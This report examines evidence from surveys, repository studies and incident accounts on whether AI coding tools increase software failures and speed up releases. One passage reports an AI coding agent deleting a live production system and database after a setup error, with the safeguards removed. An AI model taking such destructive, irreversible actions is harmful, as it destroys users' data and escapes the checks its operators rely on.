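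Together, the vendors' surveys make it very likely that incidents linked to AI are common at large companies that use it heavily. They provide much less evidence about whether AI raised the failure rate, because none of their published results compares how often AI-written and human-written changes fail.

### Google's DORA survey

The largest survey on the subject comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research group at Google. *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) drew on answers from nearly 5,000 technology professionals around the world. The survey took place in June and July 2025, according to the full text, Google's *2025 state of ai assisted software development* (2025).

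Respondents who relied more on AI tended to report higher throughput, which roughly means releasing software faster and more often. They also tended to report more instability, meaning more of their releases went wrong.

According to its *Survey Questions*, DORA asked people how much they had relied on AI at work in the previous three months, with five possible answers from "not at all" to "a great deal". To measure instability, it asked each person to estimate two percentages for the main application they work on. The first was the percentage of changes that degrade the service and then need repair. The second was the percentage of deployments in the previous six months that were unplanned and made to fix a bug users could see.

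The first of those estimates, the change failure rate, is missing from Undo's survey and from the vendors' published results. Unlike a count of incidents, the rate doesn't rise just because a team releases more.

To get from such answers to an association, researchers usually fit a regression, an equation that predicts one answer from others. In its simplest form:

instability = a + b × AI reliance + c × other characteristics + error

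The other characteristics might include the size of the company or the age of the application. The number b is the association. If b were 2, people one step higher on the AI scale would report, on average, two more failed changes in every hundred than otherwise similar people one step lower. (The 2 is only an example.)

So b describes a difference between people, while a manager wants to know what would happen to one team if it used more AI. A company under pressure to ship quickly may push its staff to use AI and also cut back on testing, in which case the haste causes the failures. Teams with fragile software may turn to AI because they have so much to repair, in which case the instability came first. The regression can adjust for such differences only as far as the survey measured them. If the best-run teams adopted AI first, b could instead understate the harm, because their low failure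 rates would hide some of it.

The same person also gave both answers in DORA's survey, and few people know their team's change failure rate exactly. Someone who distrusts the AI tools they have to use might overestimate the failures.

Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, put the finding more strongly in Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time*: "As you use more AI, you're more likely to roll back changes." That sounds like a prediction about a single team, which the survey can't support. Lightrun's *The State of AI-Powered Engineering 2026* (2026) departs further from the finding, citing DORA for the claim that "code instability is up almost 10%". That reads as a rise over time, but DORA compared people who rely on AI to different degrees.

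Despite these limits, DORA's survey is the best of them on whether AI-assisted teams have more failures, because it has a comparison group and its respondents report a failure rate. Google also sells AI coding tools, so a link between AI and instability is awkward for it to publish. However, its advice to invest in internal platforms suits its cloud business.

According to the analyst firm RedMonk, AI use was linked to instability in both 2024 and 2025, while its link with throughput turned from negative to positive. An association that appears two years in a row is unlikely to be a fluke of one sample, though the same hidden differences between teams could have produced it both times. Google Cloud (2025) attributes the instability to more changes reaching teams that lack strong automated tests and quick feedback.

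Google's *How are developers using AI?* (2025) reports that 59% of DORA's respondents said AI had a positive effect on the quality of their code, and more than 80% thought it had made them more productive.

DORA's 2025 survey is also old for this subject. The technology writer Jennifer Riggins recalls that 61% of developers in the survey had never interacted with an AI agent (Coelho, 2026, *Anthropic Scion, Google Leaving DORA, and more with Jennifer Riggins*). Its results therefore mostly describe earlier assistants. Riggins also discusses Google's decision to stop running the annual survey, which leaves no later edition to show whether the link has held now that agents are common.

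DORA published a report in May 2026 on the financial return from AI. According to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), it describes a "J curve", in which productivity dips for one to three months after a company adopts AI and then climbs. This dip is a poor explanation for the bad results in Undo's survey, unless most of the 300 leaders surveyed had adopted AI, or moved to agents, only that spring.

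### Atlassian's falling time savings

Atlassian, which makes project-management software, surveys developers every year about what slows them down. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports that the share of developers saving ten or more hours a week with AI fell from 68% to 26% in a year. *Zeitersparnis durch KI in der Softwareentwicklung sinkt* (2026), from the Swiss news site Inside IT, gives the later figure as 25%.

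Chance can't explain a fall that large, because with 1,750 developers in the first survey and about 1,100 in the second, random sampling would account for a difference of only three or four points. It is harder to tell whether the two surveys measured the same thing in the same kind of people.

The earlier figure comes from Atlassian's *The State of Developer Experience in 2025* (2025). Wakefield Research questioned 3,500 people in six countries in March 2025, half of them managers. Developers chose a range for the hours they saved each week on manual tasks:

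| Hours saved per week | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| Less than 4 | 1% |
| 4–10 | 31% |
| 11–20 | 46% |
| 21–30 | 19% |
| More than 30 | 3% |

The 68% is the sum of the last three rows. It excludes people who saved exactly ten hours, whereas the 2026 figure apparently includes them. That difference can't have caused the drop, because including them would have raised the 2026 figure.

The samples differ more. Inside IT describes the 2026 respondents as more than 1,100 professionals and just over 400 leaders worldwide, so that survey was less than half the size of the other and had a smaller proportion of managers. The two surveys questioned different people, and a different mix of countries or jobs could change the result a lot.

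Atlassian's 68% figure was probably too high. It would mean that two-thirds of developers were already saving more than a quarter of a 40-hour week in March 2025, when METR was measuring a slowdown in its trial. That same month, only 6% of 617 engineering leaders told LeadDev that AI had significantly raised productivity. Atlassian's published ranges also don't separate out people who saved nothing or lost time. Atlassian says that only 38% of developers had reported saving any time a year earlier.

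Some of the fall from 68% to 26% may therefore reflect an earlier figure that was too high. Expectations may also have changed, since a developer who has used AI for two years may no longer remember how long the work took without it, and may compare this year's tools with last year's. AI tools improved a great deal between the two surveys, so a real drop this large in the time they save would be surprising. The figures are good evidence that developers have become less impressed with the time AI saves them, but they don't reliably measure how much time it saves.

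Atlassian blames friction in the rest of the work, but press accounts differ on how many respondents found more of it. InfoQ reports that 28% found noticeably less friction than before AI, while Inside IT reports that 72% found more. The two figures add up to 100%, so Inside IT probably counted everyone who saw no clear improvement as having found more friction.

The answers within Atlassian's 2026 survey are more useful than the comparison between years. 87% of the professionals agreed that AI helps them write and deliver code faster, and 65% of developers reported extra work reviewing what it produced. Those results broadly support Undo's account of faster coding followed by more checking. However, Atlassian has its own interest in what the survey finds. SiliconANGLE's *Devs are spending only 16% of their time coding* (2026) describes a product strategy built on reducing friction outside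 coding, and the survey's other common complaints were of that kind: searching for information, meetings and unclear requirements.

InfoQ also notes that engineering leaders reported spending more time than developers on managing and correcting AI output. Undo surveyed only leaders. If they based their estimates of engineers' time partly on their own, engineers might have reported less than 16.9 hours.

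## Do records from real software projects show more failures?

Records from real software projects mostly show more failures in total, but they conflict on whether each change has become more likely to fail. These records include repositories, which store every version of a program and who changed what, issue trackers, which list the bugs people have reported, and incident logs, which list failures of the live system. They are incomplete, but they don't depend on anyone's memory of how things were before AI.

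As with the trading firm earlier, a team that doubles its output has twice as many failures to repair even if the average change is as good as before. If 5% of changes fail, 100 changes a month lead to five failures and 200 lead to ten. In general:

failures = number of changes × failure rate

A company deciding how many engineers to keep on call needs to know the total number of failures, while someone who wants to know whether AI writes worse code than people do needs the failure rate, which is the share of changes that fail. Increases in the number of changes and in the failure rate multiply. If a team releases 20% more changes and the failure rate rises by 30%, failures go up by 56%, because 1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56.

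A failure rate also depends on the unit used. Many studies count failures per pull request, which is a code change that a developer submits for review before the team merges it. A pull request may change one line or a thousand. If AI makes pull requests longer, failures per pull request can rise even if failures per line do not.

### Faros AI's data on 22,000 developers

*The Acceleration Whiplash* (Faros AI, 2026) reports the most alarming figures. Faros AI sells analytics software that collects data from a company's engineering systems, and the report uses about two years of this data from 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams. Faros AI measured AI adoption as the share of developers who used an AI coding tool in a given week, and studied teams as that share rose above 50%. It compared each team's two quarters of lowest adoption with its two quarters of highest adoption.

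| Measure | Change from low to high adoption | Count or rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs per developer | +54% | Count, per person |
| Incidents per month | +57.9% | Count |
| Bugs per pull request | +28.7% | Rate |
| Incidents per pull request | +242.7% | Rate |
| Share of tickets that someone reopened | +12.6% | Rate |
| Tasks that went back to "in progress", per developer | +13.8% | Count, per person |
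| Lines deleted for each line added | +861% | Ratio |

The bug figures are fairly consistent with each other. Merged pull requests per developer rose by 16.2% and bugs per developer rose by 54%, which implies about 33% more bugs per pull request (1.54 ÷ 1.162 ≈ 1.33), close to the 28.7% that Faros AI reports. The rise in bugs per pull request accounts for more of the increase in bugs per developer than the rise in pull requests does.

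The incident figures are inconsistent. The same division gives a rise of about 36% in incidents per pull request, but the published figure is 242.7%. For both published incident figures to be right, pull requests would have had to fall by more than half. The two figures probably cover different teams, since Faros AI accepted any measure for which at least six companies had data. A few teams that began with almost no incidents could also have raised the average, because a team that goes from one incident per 1,000 pull requests to five shows a rise of 400%. Faros AI writes at one point that incidents "have tripled", but the monthly number rose by 57.9%. The 242.7% figure is best ignored until Faros AI explains the gap.

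Pull requests also became 51.3% larger on average. Dividing the rise in bugs per pull request by the rise in size gives about 15% fewer bugs per changed line (1.287 ÷ 1.513 ≈ 0.85). This rough calculation from averages leaves open the possibility that AI-assisted code is no buggier per line than earlier code, and that pull requests contain more bugs because they are larger. Larger pull requests can still do harm because they are harder to review and undo. Faros AI says it plans to examine the effect of size in a future edition.

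The 861% increase means that, for each line they added, teams deleted 9.6 times as many lines as before. This could be rework, if developers were throwing away AI-written code that turned out badly, but they may instead have used AI to replace old systems they hadn't had time to replace before. Faros AI accepts that its data can't separate these explanations. The smaller rises in reopened tickets and restarted tasks are better evidence of rework, because in both cases somebody had to revisit work that had already progressed.

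Faros AI's method has two larger weaknesses. First, it has no comparison group. AI use grew over the two years, so a team's low-adoption quarters will mostly be its earlier ones, and the effect of AI gets mixed in with anything else that changed, such as staff cuts or stricter logging of incidents. Second, Faros AI published only the measures that had a statistically significant correlation with AI use, so readers would not see a measure of quality that held steady. Faros AI sells tools for monitoring engineering work, which gives it little incentive to fix either problem.

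Faros AI openly disagrees with Google's DORA group, which concluded from its survey that strong engineering practices protect a team from AI's downsides. Faros AI found the same decline in quality at organizations that had performed well before AI. It argues that surveys record how productive developers feel, and that the damage appears later and elsewhere. But DORA's respondents also reported more failed releases where people relied more on AI, so the two groups agree on the direction of the trend and disagree about whether strong practices protect against it. Neither group reported much about autonomous agents, which opened fewer than 1% of pull requests on their own in Faros AI's data.

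### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) looks much more closely at a single company, a mid-sized firm that makes customer-support software for other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, along with logs of who used which AI tool and when.

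The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company was labelling about 90% of pull requests as AI-written. But the share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly.

The researchers also compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI. They estimated that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, each developer was opening 1.8 times as many pull requests and 1.4 times as many reverts. Because pull requests grew faster than reverts, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell by about a fifth.

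Reverts capture only some of what goes wrong, though. Engineers tend to revert a change when it breaks something obvious soon after release and they can tell which change did it. At the trading firm from the earlier example, the rounding defect stayed hidden for a week and then showed up as a stalled queue. By then other engineers might have built on the new routine, so undoing it would break their work too, and the team would probably write a correction instead. A revert count would miss that incident, as well as code that is slow or that works but nobody can follow. AI could even lower the number of reverts without improving the code, because engineers have less reason to go back to the old version when an agent can write a correction in minutes.

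However, bug-fix pull requests per developer at the company rose to 2.6 times their earlier number, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests of all kinds. Bug fixes made up about 14% of a developer's pull requests before the order to double output, and the estimates imply a share of around 20% by April 2026.

That could mean AI was creating more bugs, or that it had made fixing bugs so easy that developers were finally clearing old ones. He and his colleagues had no data from the issue tracker, so they couldn't date the bugs, but they did check what developers did in the week after merging an AI-written pull request. These developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than developers who had merged other pull requests, and 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there. They were busier in general, not especially with repairs, which is mild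 evidence for the second explanation. The evidence is limited because the researchers couldn't see whether a fix touched the same code, and because they sorted pull requests by their titles, which AI tools write more uniformly than people do.

Human reviewers fell behind as the company's pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier volume. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, which doubled the load on each one. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%. The share on which a person wrote a comment, a better sign that somebody had read the code, fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Faros AI's teams also merged 31.3% more pull requests without any review.

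The revert rate may have stayed flat despite much less human checking because the code was good enough not to need it, or because the automated reviewers were catching the mistakes. Problems may also remain undiscovered in code that nobody has read closely. He and colleagues consider their results evidence against a sudden drop in quality but say they cannot rule out slower damage.

Conditions at this company were also close to ideal for AI. It paid for the tools without limits, and many of its repositories were new. In repositories from before 2022, developers' output rose by only about 12% when they adopted AI, and the increase was not statistically significant. The leaders in Undo's survey are mostly responsible for old, complex code, so a good result at this company gives them little reassurance.

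*Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (2026) covers a language that many of Undo's customers use. It also found that engineers reverted AI-written changes less often, at about 0.9 times the rate for human-written ones. However, AI-written changes took more work to get into production. They failed to build about 1.3 times as often, and reviewers raised 1.92 times as many objections that the author had to resolve before submitting the code. In production, the memory use of functions written largely by AI had grown to nearly 1.36 times its baseline by early 2026, compared with 1.25 times for human-written functions. This gives some support to Undo's leaders, who had complained of poorly optimized code in production, a problem that revert counts don't measure.

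### Projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study also led by Hao He, looked at what happened when open-source projects adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Anyone can read the code of such projects, and the researchers found 806 whose repositories contained a Cursor configuration file. They used the date the file first appeared as the adoption date. Most of those dates fall between August 2024 and March 2025.

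For comparison they chose 1,380 projects that had not adopted Cursor. They matched these to the adopters by programming language, age and recent activity, so that the two groups had been developing in similar ways beforehand. They then used a method called difference-in-differences, which in its simplest form is:

effect = (change among adopters) − (change among similar projects that didn't adopt)

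If warnings rose from 100 to 140 in the Cursor projects and from 100 to 110 in the others, the estimated effect would be 30 extra warnings. Subtracting one rise from the other removes the effect of anything that influenced all the projects equally, which Faros AI's before-and-after comparison cannot do. But it doesn't remove differences between matched projects that the researchers can't see, such as when a team installs Cursor because it is about to rush out a big new version.

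In the first month, the projects added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but this gain had disappeared after two months. To measure quality, the researchers ran SonarQube, the checking program mentioned earlier, on each month's code. Warnings about possible faults rose by 30%, and a score for how hard the code is to follow rose by about 42%. Both were still higher six months after adoption, when the published month-by-month estimates end. The rise in duplicated code was too small to distinguish from chance.

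The warnings and the complexity score are both totals for a whole project, so both should rise as a project grows. When He and colleagues used a second model to account for the growth in code, Cursor no longer had a significant effect on warnings. The projects had more warnings because they had more code. But complexity was still about 9% higher with Cursor after allowing for size, which suggests that the tool's code was harder to follow than what the developers would have written without it.

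Neither measure is a count of failures. SonarQube's warnings include false alarms, and complicated code can run well for years. The connection to failures is indirect, in that code that is hard to follow should take longer to repair when it breaks. The researchers' models also link rising complexity to slower work later, but the researchers doubt that this alone could have erased the gain in speed within two months. They suspect that many developers got frustrated and stopped using Cursor.

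The typical project in the study had three contributors and used tools from 2024 and early 2025, so the results don't apply directly to a bank in late 2026. A follow-up suggests that how a team uses agents makes a difference. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) graded projects by the maturity of their AI practices. In the least mature group, quality fell after the project adopted an agent and showed little sign of recovering. In the other groups, quality also fell at first, but the decline later eased. The paper associates smaller declines in quality with written instructions for agents that a team stores alongside its code. Careful teams are more likely to write such instructions, so some of the benefit may come from their care. The heaviest users of agents had the most mature practices but still accumulated 31% more duplicated code.

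### Agents' changes compared with people's

The studies so far follow teams or projects over time. Others directly compare changes written by agents with changes written by people.

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, did this with popular projects on GitHub, the main site where developers share code. For every merged pull request, they looked for a later one, within 30 days, that was marked as a fix and edited at least one of the same files. Because such an edit may be unrelated to the earlier change, they used an AI model to check whether the second pull request in each pair repaired something the first had introduced. They then checked a sample by hand and found that 90% of the repairs the model had identified were correct.

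About 23% of all the agents' pull requests had a possible fix, but only 4.5% had a confirmed one. Counting the possible fixes without checking them would have overstated the problem about fivefold.

In the period with data on both groups, which ended in June 2025, 3.68% of agents' pull requests needed a confirmed fix, compared with 2.34% of people's. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Because these figures are rates, agents producing more work can't explain the difference. The gap is small in absolute terms, at about 13 extra fixes per 1,000 pull requests. In the wider set of agents' work, about 70% of the fixes came from the same agent that had made the mistake.

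Other comparisons favor the agents. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with the same number by people, all from Python projects. It traced the lines repaired in bug fixes back to the changes that had introduced them. Agents' pull requests were slightly less likely to contain such a change at every stage of the projects' use of agents, but the difference was statistically significant at only one of the four stages, and tiny even there.

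*Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (2026) counted changes that might break other code, such as removing a function that another program calls. It found them in 3.45% of agents' patches and 7.40% of people's. Those rates are averages over all kinds of work, though, and the title describes agents as risky when they maintain existing code, which is most of what engineers at large old companies do.

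In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched far more code, over 180 million repositories, for traces of agents in commits (the saved changes that make up a project). Whether developers revert an agent's commits more often than human ones can depend on the agent. They reverted 1.1% of the commits made with Anthropic's Claude Code, compared with 1.6% of human commits in the same projects. But they reverted 1.38% of the commits made with OpenHands, an open-source agent, compared with 1.03% of human commits.

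Their census also helps explain why these studies disagree. OpenAI's agent Codex appears almost entirely in pull requests and Claude Code almost entirely in commits, so studies of pull requests and studies of commits largely cover different tools. Of the 4,505 agent pull requests that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues could follow for 30 days, 2,049 came from Codex and only 63 from Claude Code.

A second difficulty is that AI-written code can be hard to identify. Of the 850,157 Claude Code commits in Khosravani and Mockus's census, only 3.3% came from the agent's own account. Most of the others credited Claude in the commit message, but many agents leave no trace in commits. Any study that counts code as human because it shows no sign of AI will therefore have some AI-written code in its human group. This makes the two groups look more alike than they are, so a real difference, in either direction,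 would probably be larger than the published one.

Choice of task may matter more than either of these. People decide what to hand to an agent, and if they hand over the easy jobs, the agent's code will look reliable. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026), one of the few studies to use a company's own record of production incidents, describes a system Meta built to pick out low-risk changes and review them automatically. Those changes caused production incidents at one-fiftieth of the rate of other changes. This figure doesn't compare AI with people, but if sorting changes by risk can produce a fiftyfold difference, a ratio of 1.6 or 0.9 between agents and people could easily come from the kind of work each was doing.

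### Amazon's outages of March 2026

Few companies publish their incident logs, so outsiders usually hear about AI's role in an outage from press reports and company statements. In March 2026, press reports and Amazon's statements contradicted each other about AI's role in a series of outages that affected the company's website and app.

Amazon called a meeting to review the failures. According to Nolan (2026), in the Fortune article *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, CNBC and the Financial Times saw internal documents that cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". CNBC reported that someone had deleted the reference to AI before the meeting.

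Amazon replied that this was a regular weekly operations meeting. It said that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that AI did not cause it. Amazon blamed an error by an engineering team and said its systems had let the error do more damage than it should have. The Financial Times reported that an earlier outage at Amazon's cloud business, in December, happened after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own AI coding tool, make changes. Amazon attributed that outage to "user error".

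The deletion is suspicious but inconclusive. Someone may have removed an embarrassing truth, or may have corrected a first guess after the engineers investigated. Amazon has an interest in blaming the user because it sells AI coding tools, and reporters have an interest in a story about AI bringing down Amazon's online shop.

The two accounts may also differ less than they seem to. In the case in Nolan's title, an engineer, Alexey Grigorev, was using Claude Code to update a website. A small setup mistake on a new laptop left the agent unable to tell the live system from duplicates that were safe to delete, and it deleted the live system, including a database with years of course material. Grigorev recovered the data with help from Amazon's cloud support staff, and later admitted that he had relied too much on the agent and removed checks that would have prevented the deletion. The loss required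 all three of Grigorev's setup mistake, the agent's destructive action and the lack of a safeguard. An incident report that allows only one cause could accurately list it as user error, an AI failure or a missing safeguard.

Amazon says that AI was involved in one of the outages but did not cause it. An Amazon leader answering Undo's survey could therefore fairly have reported an incident linked to AI coding tools.

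### What the difference between counts and rates explains

Differences in the amount of code produced explain much of the apparent conflict. The company that doubled its output had more reverts, but it reverted a smaller share of its changes. The Cursor projects had more warnings, roughly in proportion to their extra code. Higher output also explains part of the rise in bugs per developer that Faros AI reported.

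A larger volume of code can't explain a rise in a rate. The 28.7% increase in bugs per pull request that Faros AI found may come from larger pull requests, but the extra complexity in the Cursor projects remained after the researchers allowed for size. Volume also doesn't explain the agents' higher rate of follow-up fixes. That higher rate doesn't necessarily conflict with the studies that found fewer reverts, because a team that patches an agent's mistakes instead of undoing them will have many fixes and few reverts.

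The disagreement between Takerngsaksiri and colleagues and Mazloomzadeh and colleagues is harder to resolve. Both compared rates of bugs using the same public collection of agents' pull requests, but the first study found that agents did worse than people, while the second found that they did about as well or slightly better. The second study covered only Python and ran until November 2025, five months longer than the first, so the agents may have improved in the meantime. The first is more convincing about the tools of early 2025 because it checked each fix individually and compared agents with people within the same projects. Neither study is much evidence about the agents that companies were using by the time of Undo's survey.

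Even if the less favorable result still holds, almost half of the extra repair work at a company that doubled its output would come from the added volume. At the human rate of 2.34%, 1,000 pull requests a month lead to about 23 follow-up fixes, and 2,000 lead to about 47. If agents wrote all 2,000 and their rate was 3.68%, there would be about 74. Of the roughly 50 additional fixes, about 23 would come from merging more code and about 27 from the agents' higher rate.

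## If code is written faster, why are releases not?

In Undo's survey, 79% of leaders said their release cycles were no faster than before AI. Fixing agents' mistakes takes up some of the time engineers save on writing code, and changes can also be delayed at several other stages before they reach customers. Writing code faster speeds up releases only as far as those stages can keep up.

### From an idea to a release

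Suppose the trading firm from earlier wants to accept a new type of order. A product manager decides how the order should work, and a lawyer checks it against the exchange's rules. An engineer or an agent then writes the code on a feature branch, a separate copy of the program where unfinished work can't affect anyone else. The engineer opens a pull request, and a colleague reviews the code. An automated system builds the program and tests that it still works, a practice called continuous integration (CI).

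If the change passes, the engineer merges it into the main branch, the shared version of the code that the firm releases from. The change goes live on the next release date, perhaps with 50 others. If it then fails, somebody has to find the root cause and take a fix through the same review, testing and release.

Work can queue before any of these stages. An essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly argues that delays have always come mainly from product decisions, design reviews, compliance and release procedures, rather than from writing code. Atlassian's *The Agentic Pivot* reports that the extra code puts pressure on bottlenecks before and after coding.

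AI also adds code to the review queue that would not otherwise have been written. In *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026), Harjot Gill, who runs CodeRabbit, a company that sells AI code review, says that product managers used to choose features carefully because engineers' time was expensive. Now anyone can turn an idea into code, so reviewers receive much more of it. According to the O'Reilly essay, 27% of AI-assisted work at Anthropic would not have been done without AI. Some of that work is valuable, but the same reviewers have to check all of it.

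### How much time faster coding can save

If only one stage gets faster, a formula known as Amdahl's law gives the effect on the whole:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of total time spent on coding, and s is how many times faster coding becomes. If coding is 30% of the total and its speed doubles, the whole process becomes 1 ÷ (0.7 + 0.15), or about 1.18, times as fast. A 12-week release cycle would shrink to 10.2 weeks. Even if coding took no time, the cycle would last 8.4 weeks.

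Coding's actual share of the work may be smaller. *Current impact of AI on engineering velocity*, by DX, which sells tools for measuring engineering teams, refers to "the remaining 86 percent of engineering work", which leaves 14% for coding. Doubling the speed of that 14% would shorten the 12-week cycle by less than a week, which a leader could easily miss.

The saving is also easy to lose. In the 30% example, faster coding saves 15 hours out of every 100. That saving disappears if the other stages grow from 70 hours to 85, a rise of about 21%.

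Queues can cause that kind of growth. Suppose the firm's reviewers can clear 50 changes a week. When engineers submit 40, the reviewers keep up. When AI raises the number to 60, the backlog grows by 10 a week. After 12 weeks, 120 changes are waiting, and a new one will wait about 2.4 weeks for review. The team now merges 50 changes a week instead of 40, an increase of 25%, but each change takes longer to arrive.

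Delays grow even before the reviewers reach their limit. In the simplest queueing model, where changes arrive at random and some take longer to review than others, the average time from submission to approval is:

time in weeks = 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals)

With a capacity of 50 and 40 arrivals, the delay is a tenth of a week, or half a working day. With 48 arrivals, it is two and a half days. A 20% rise in arrivals makes the delay five times as long.

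Real teams don't let a backlog grow forever. They can add reviewers, read less carefully or skip some reviews, as the company that doubled its output did.

*AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers a CI survey published in October 2026 by JetBrains, which makes programming tools. Teams using AI said that the volume of generated changes slowed reviews and made reliability hard to assess. They also had trouble tracking which changes AI had made. Pogorelec doesn't report how many teams had each complaint.

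Kerner cites a CodeRabbit-sponsored LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and leaders. Review capacity was the biggest bottleneck for 45% of them. Reviews had become slower for 38% and faster for 25%. Two-thirds said pull requests had grown, and larger pull requests take longer to review.

### From 180% more commits to 30% more releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of the gain in coding carries through to releases. The economists studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, using public records of their work and Microsoft's data on who used its AI tools. They compared three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types; interactive agents, which work while a developer supervises; and autonomous agents, which take a whole task and return a pull request.

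The researchers used an event study, which lines up developers by the week they first used a tool. They matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active at the same point one year earlier. They chose the earlier year because someone who seemed not to use AI in 2025 might have been using it privately. They also required the match to have opened a pull request on the equivalent date, since people often try new tools when they are busy.

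They then divided each person's weekly output by that person's own average before adoption, and subtracted the match's result from the adopter's. If an adopter went from 10 commits a week to 22 while the match went from 10 to 11, the effect would be 2.2 − 1.1, or a gain of 110%. These are the average effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption:

| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
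|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not estimated |

The main result is the sum across the rows, a rise of about 180% in commits and about 30% in releases. The release figure combines an estimate for autocomplete users in 2022 with one for agent users in 2025, and no single group of developers released 30% more. It also leaves out autonomous agents, which could not publish releases themselves.

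Results varied by product too. Claude Code users made 29% more releases. For GitHub's interactive agent, commits rose by 43%, but the estimated increase in releases was about 1%. For OpenAI's Codex, commits rose by 94%, but the estimated increase in releases was zero.

To check whether they were only detecting busy periods, the researchers ran the same analysis on two tools without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, and Docker, which packages software to run the same way on any machine, had an effect of 23%. Busy periods might therefore explain some of the 109% gain from interactive agents, but not most of it.

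Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a "weak link" model, in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. More code is of limited use if nobody has more time to review it. If the previous stage's output grows by a factor A and human effort stays the same, the next stage's output grows by:

(θ × A^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

The number θ measures how strongly a stage's output responds to input from the previous stage. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily extra input can replace human effort, and a value below 1 means that a stage needs both. The best fit was θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. With those values, doubling output at one stage raises output by 43% at the next and by 25% at the one after that. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise the next stage's output by only 59%.

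The researchers fitted those values to autocomplete alone and assumed they were the same at every stage. They call the model highly stylized. They also didn't measure how long changes waited for review, so they inferred the human bottleneck from the falling percentages. The percentages could also fall because developers put more into each release. A project that publishes a new version every month may keep that schedule even when each version contains twice as many features.

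The researchers also found that the number of new iPhone apps released each month rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 to about 100,000 by April 2026, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not grow. The extra apps may be worse, or users may not have found them.

The study is also a limited guide to Undo's sample for other reasons. It covers only public projects, not internal company software. The researchers could not calculate a percentage change in releases for anyone who had made no releases in the weeks before adoption, which left 2,800 of 17,346 Claude Code users. Hobbyists also count as much as full-time engineers in the averages. Among the most active quarter of developers, interactive agents raised commits by 62%, compared with an average of 109%. But the gain among early Claude Code users rose sharply after a stronger model came out in November 2025, so the figures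 may understate what agents do now.

### Builds and tests at CircleCI

CircleCI sells a service that builds and tests code automatically, so its records cover the stages between coding and release. Its report *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026) draws on 28.7 million automated runs from September 2025. The average number of runs per day was 59% higher than a year earlier, but the median team's was only 4% higher. A few very heavy users pulled up the average, including one with about 136,000 runs a day.

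Most of the growth was on feature branches:

| Team | Change in runs on feature branches | Change in runs on the main branch |
|---|---|---|
| Median | +15% | −7% |
| Top 10% | +49% | +1% |
| Top 5% | +85% | +26% |

On the main branch, 70.8% of runs succeeded, the lowest rate in more than five years. CircleCI treats this as a sign that code quality is falling. A failed run often means a test caught a mistake before customers saw it, and can also result from an unreliable test, so the other 29.2% is not a rate of production failures. But failed runs still delay releases. The typical team took 72 minutes to get from a failed run to a successful one, 13% longer than the year before, although recovery on the main branch became slightly faster.

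Changes piling up before the merge could produce this pattern, but there are other explanations. CircleCI counts runs rather than releases, and a team that merges larger changes less often will have fewer runs on its main branch even if it delivers just as much. Larger pull requests were common in Faros AI's data. CircleCI also attributes the pattern to AI without comparing teams that use it with teams that don't.

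The success of the top 5% is also uncertain. Bowley points out in *More code, less delivery* that the average run in that group's published figures takes six seconds, which is hardly long enough to build and test a large program. Some of those runs may be trivial automated jobs.

CircleCI's *2026 Q2 State of Software Delivery* (2026) reports an improvement by March 2026. The success rate on the main branch was back up to 76.7%, and the median team's main-branch runs were level with a year earlier instead of falling. Feature-branch runs were up 7.7%, so the typical team was still testing more code without merging more often.

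### Why so few of Undo's leaders saw a gain

A 30% rise in releases would shorten the average time between them by about 23%. Many of the leaders Undo surveyed should have noticed a change of that size, yet at most 21% reported faster cycles.

Other surveys are more favorable to AI than Undo's. Bain's *The Rise of the AI Development Life Cycle* reports that 53% of companies were seeing faster release cycles and shorter time to market. In Harness' *The AI Velocity Paradox*, a majority of the 900 engineers and managers surveyed said that AI assistants led to faster shipping. Harness' *The AI Multiplier Effect* found that 45% of very frequent AI users deployed daily or more often, compared with 15% of occasional users. Teams that already released quickly may have adopted AI more eagerly, so that gap is weak evidence that AI use led to more frequent releases.

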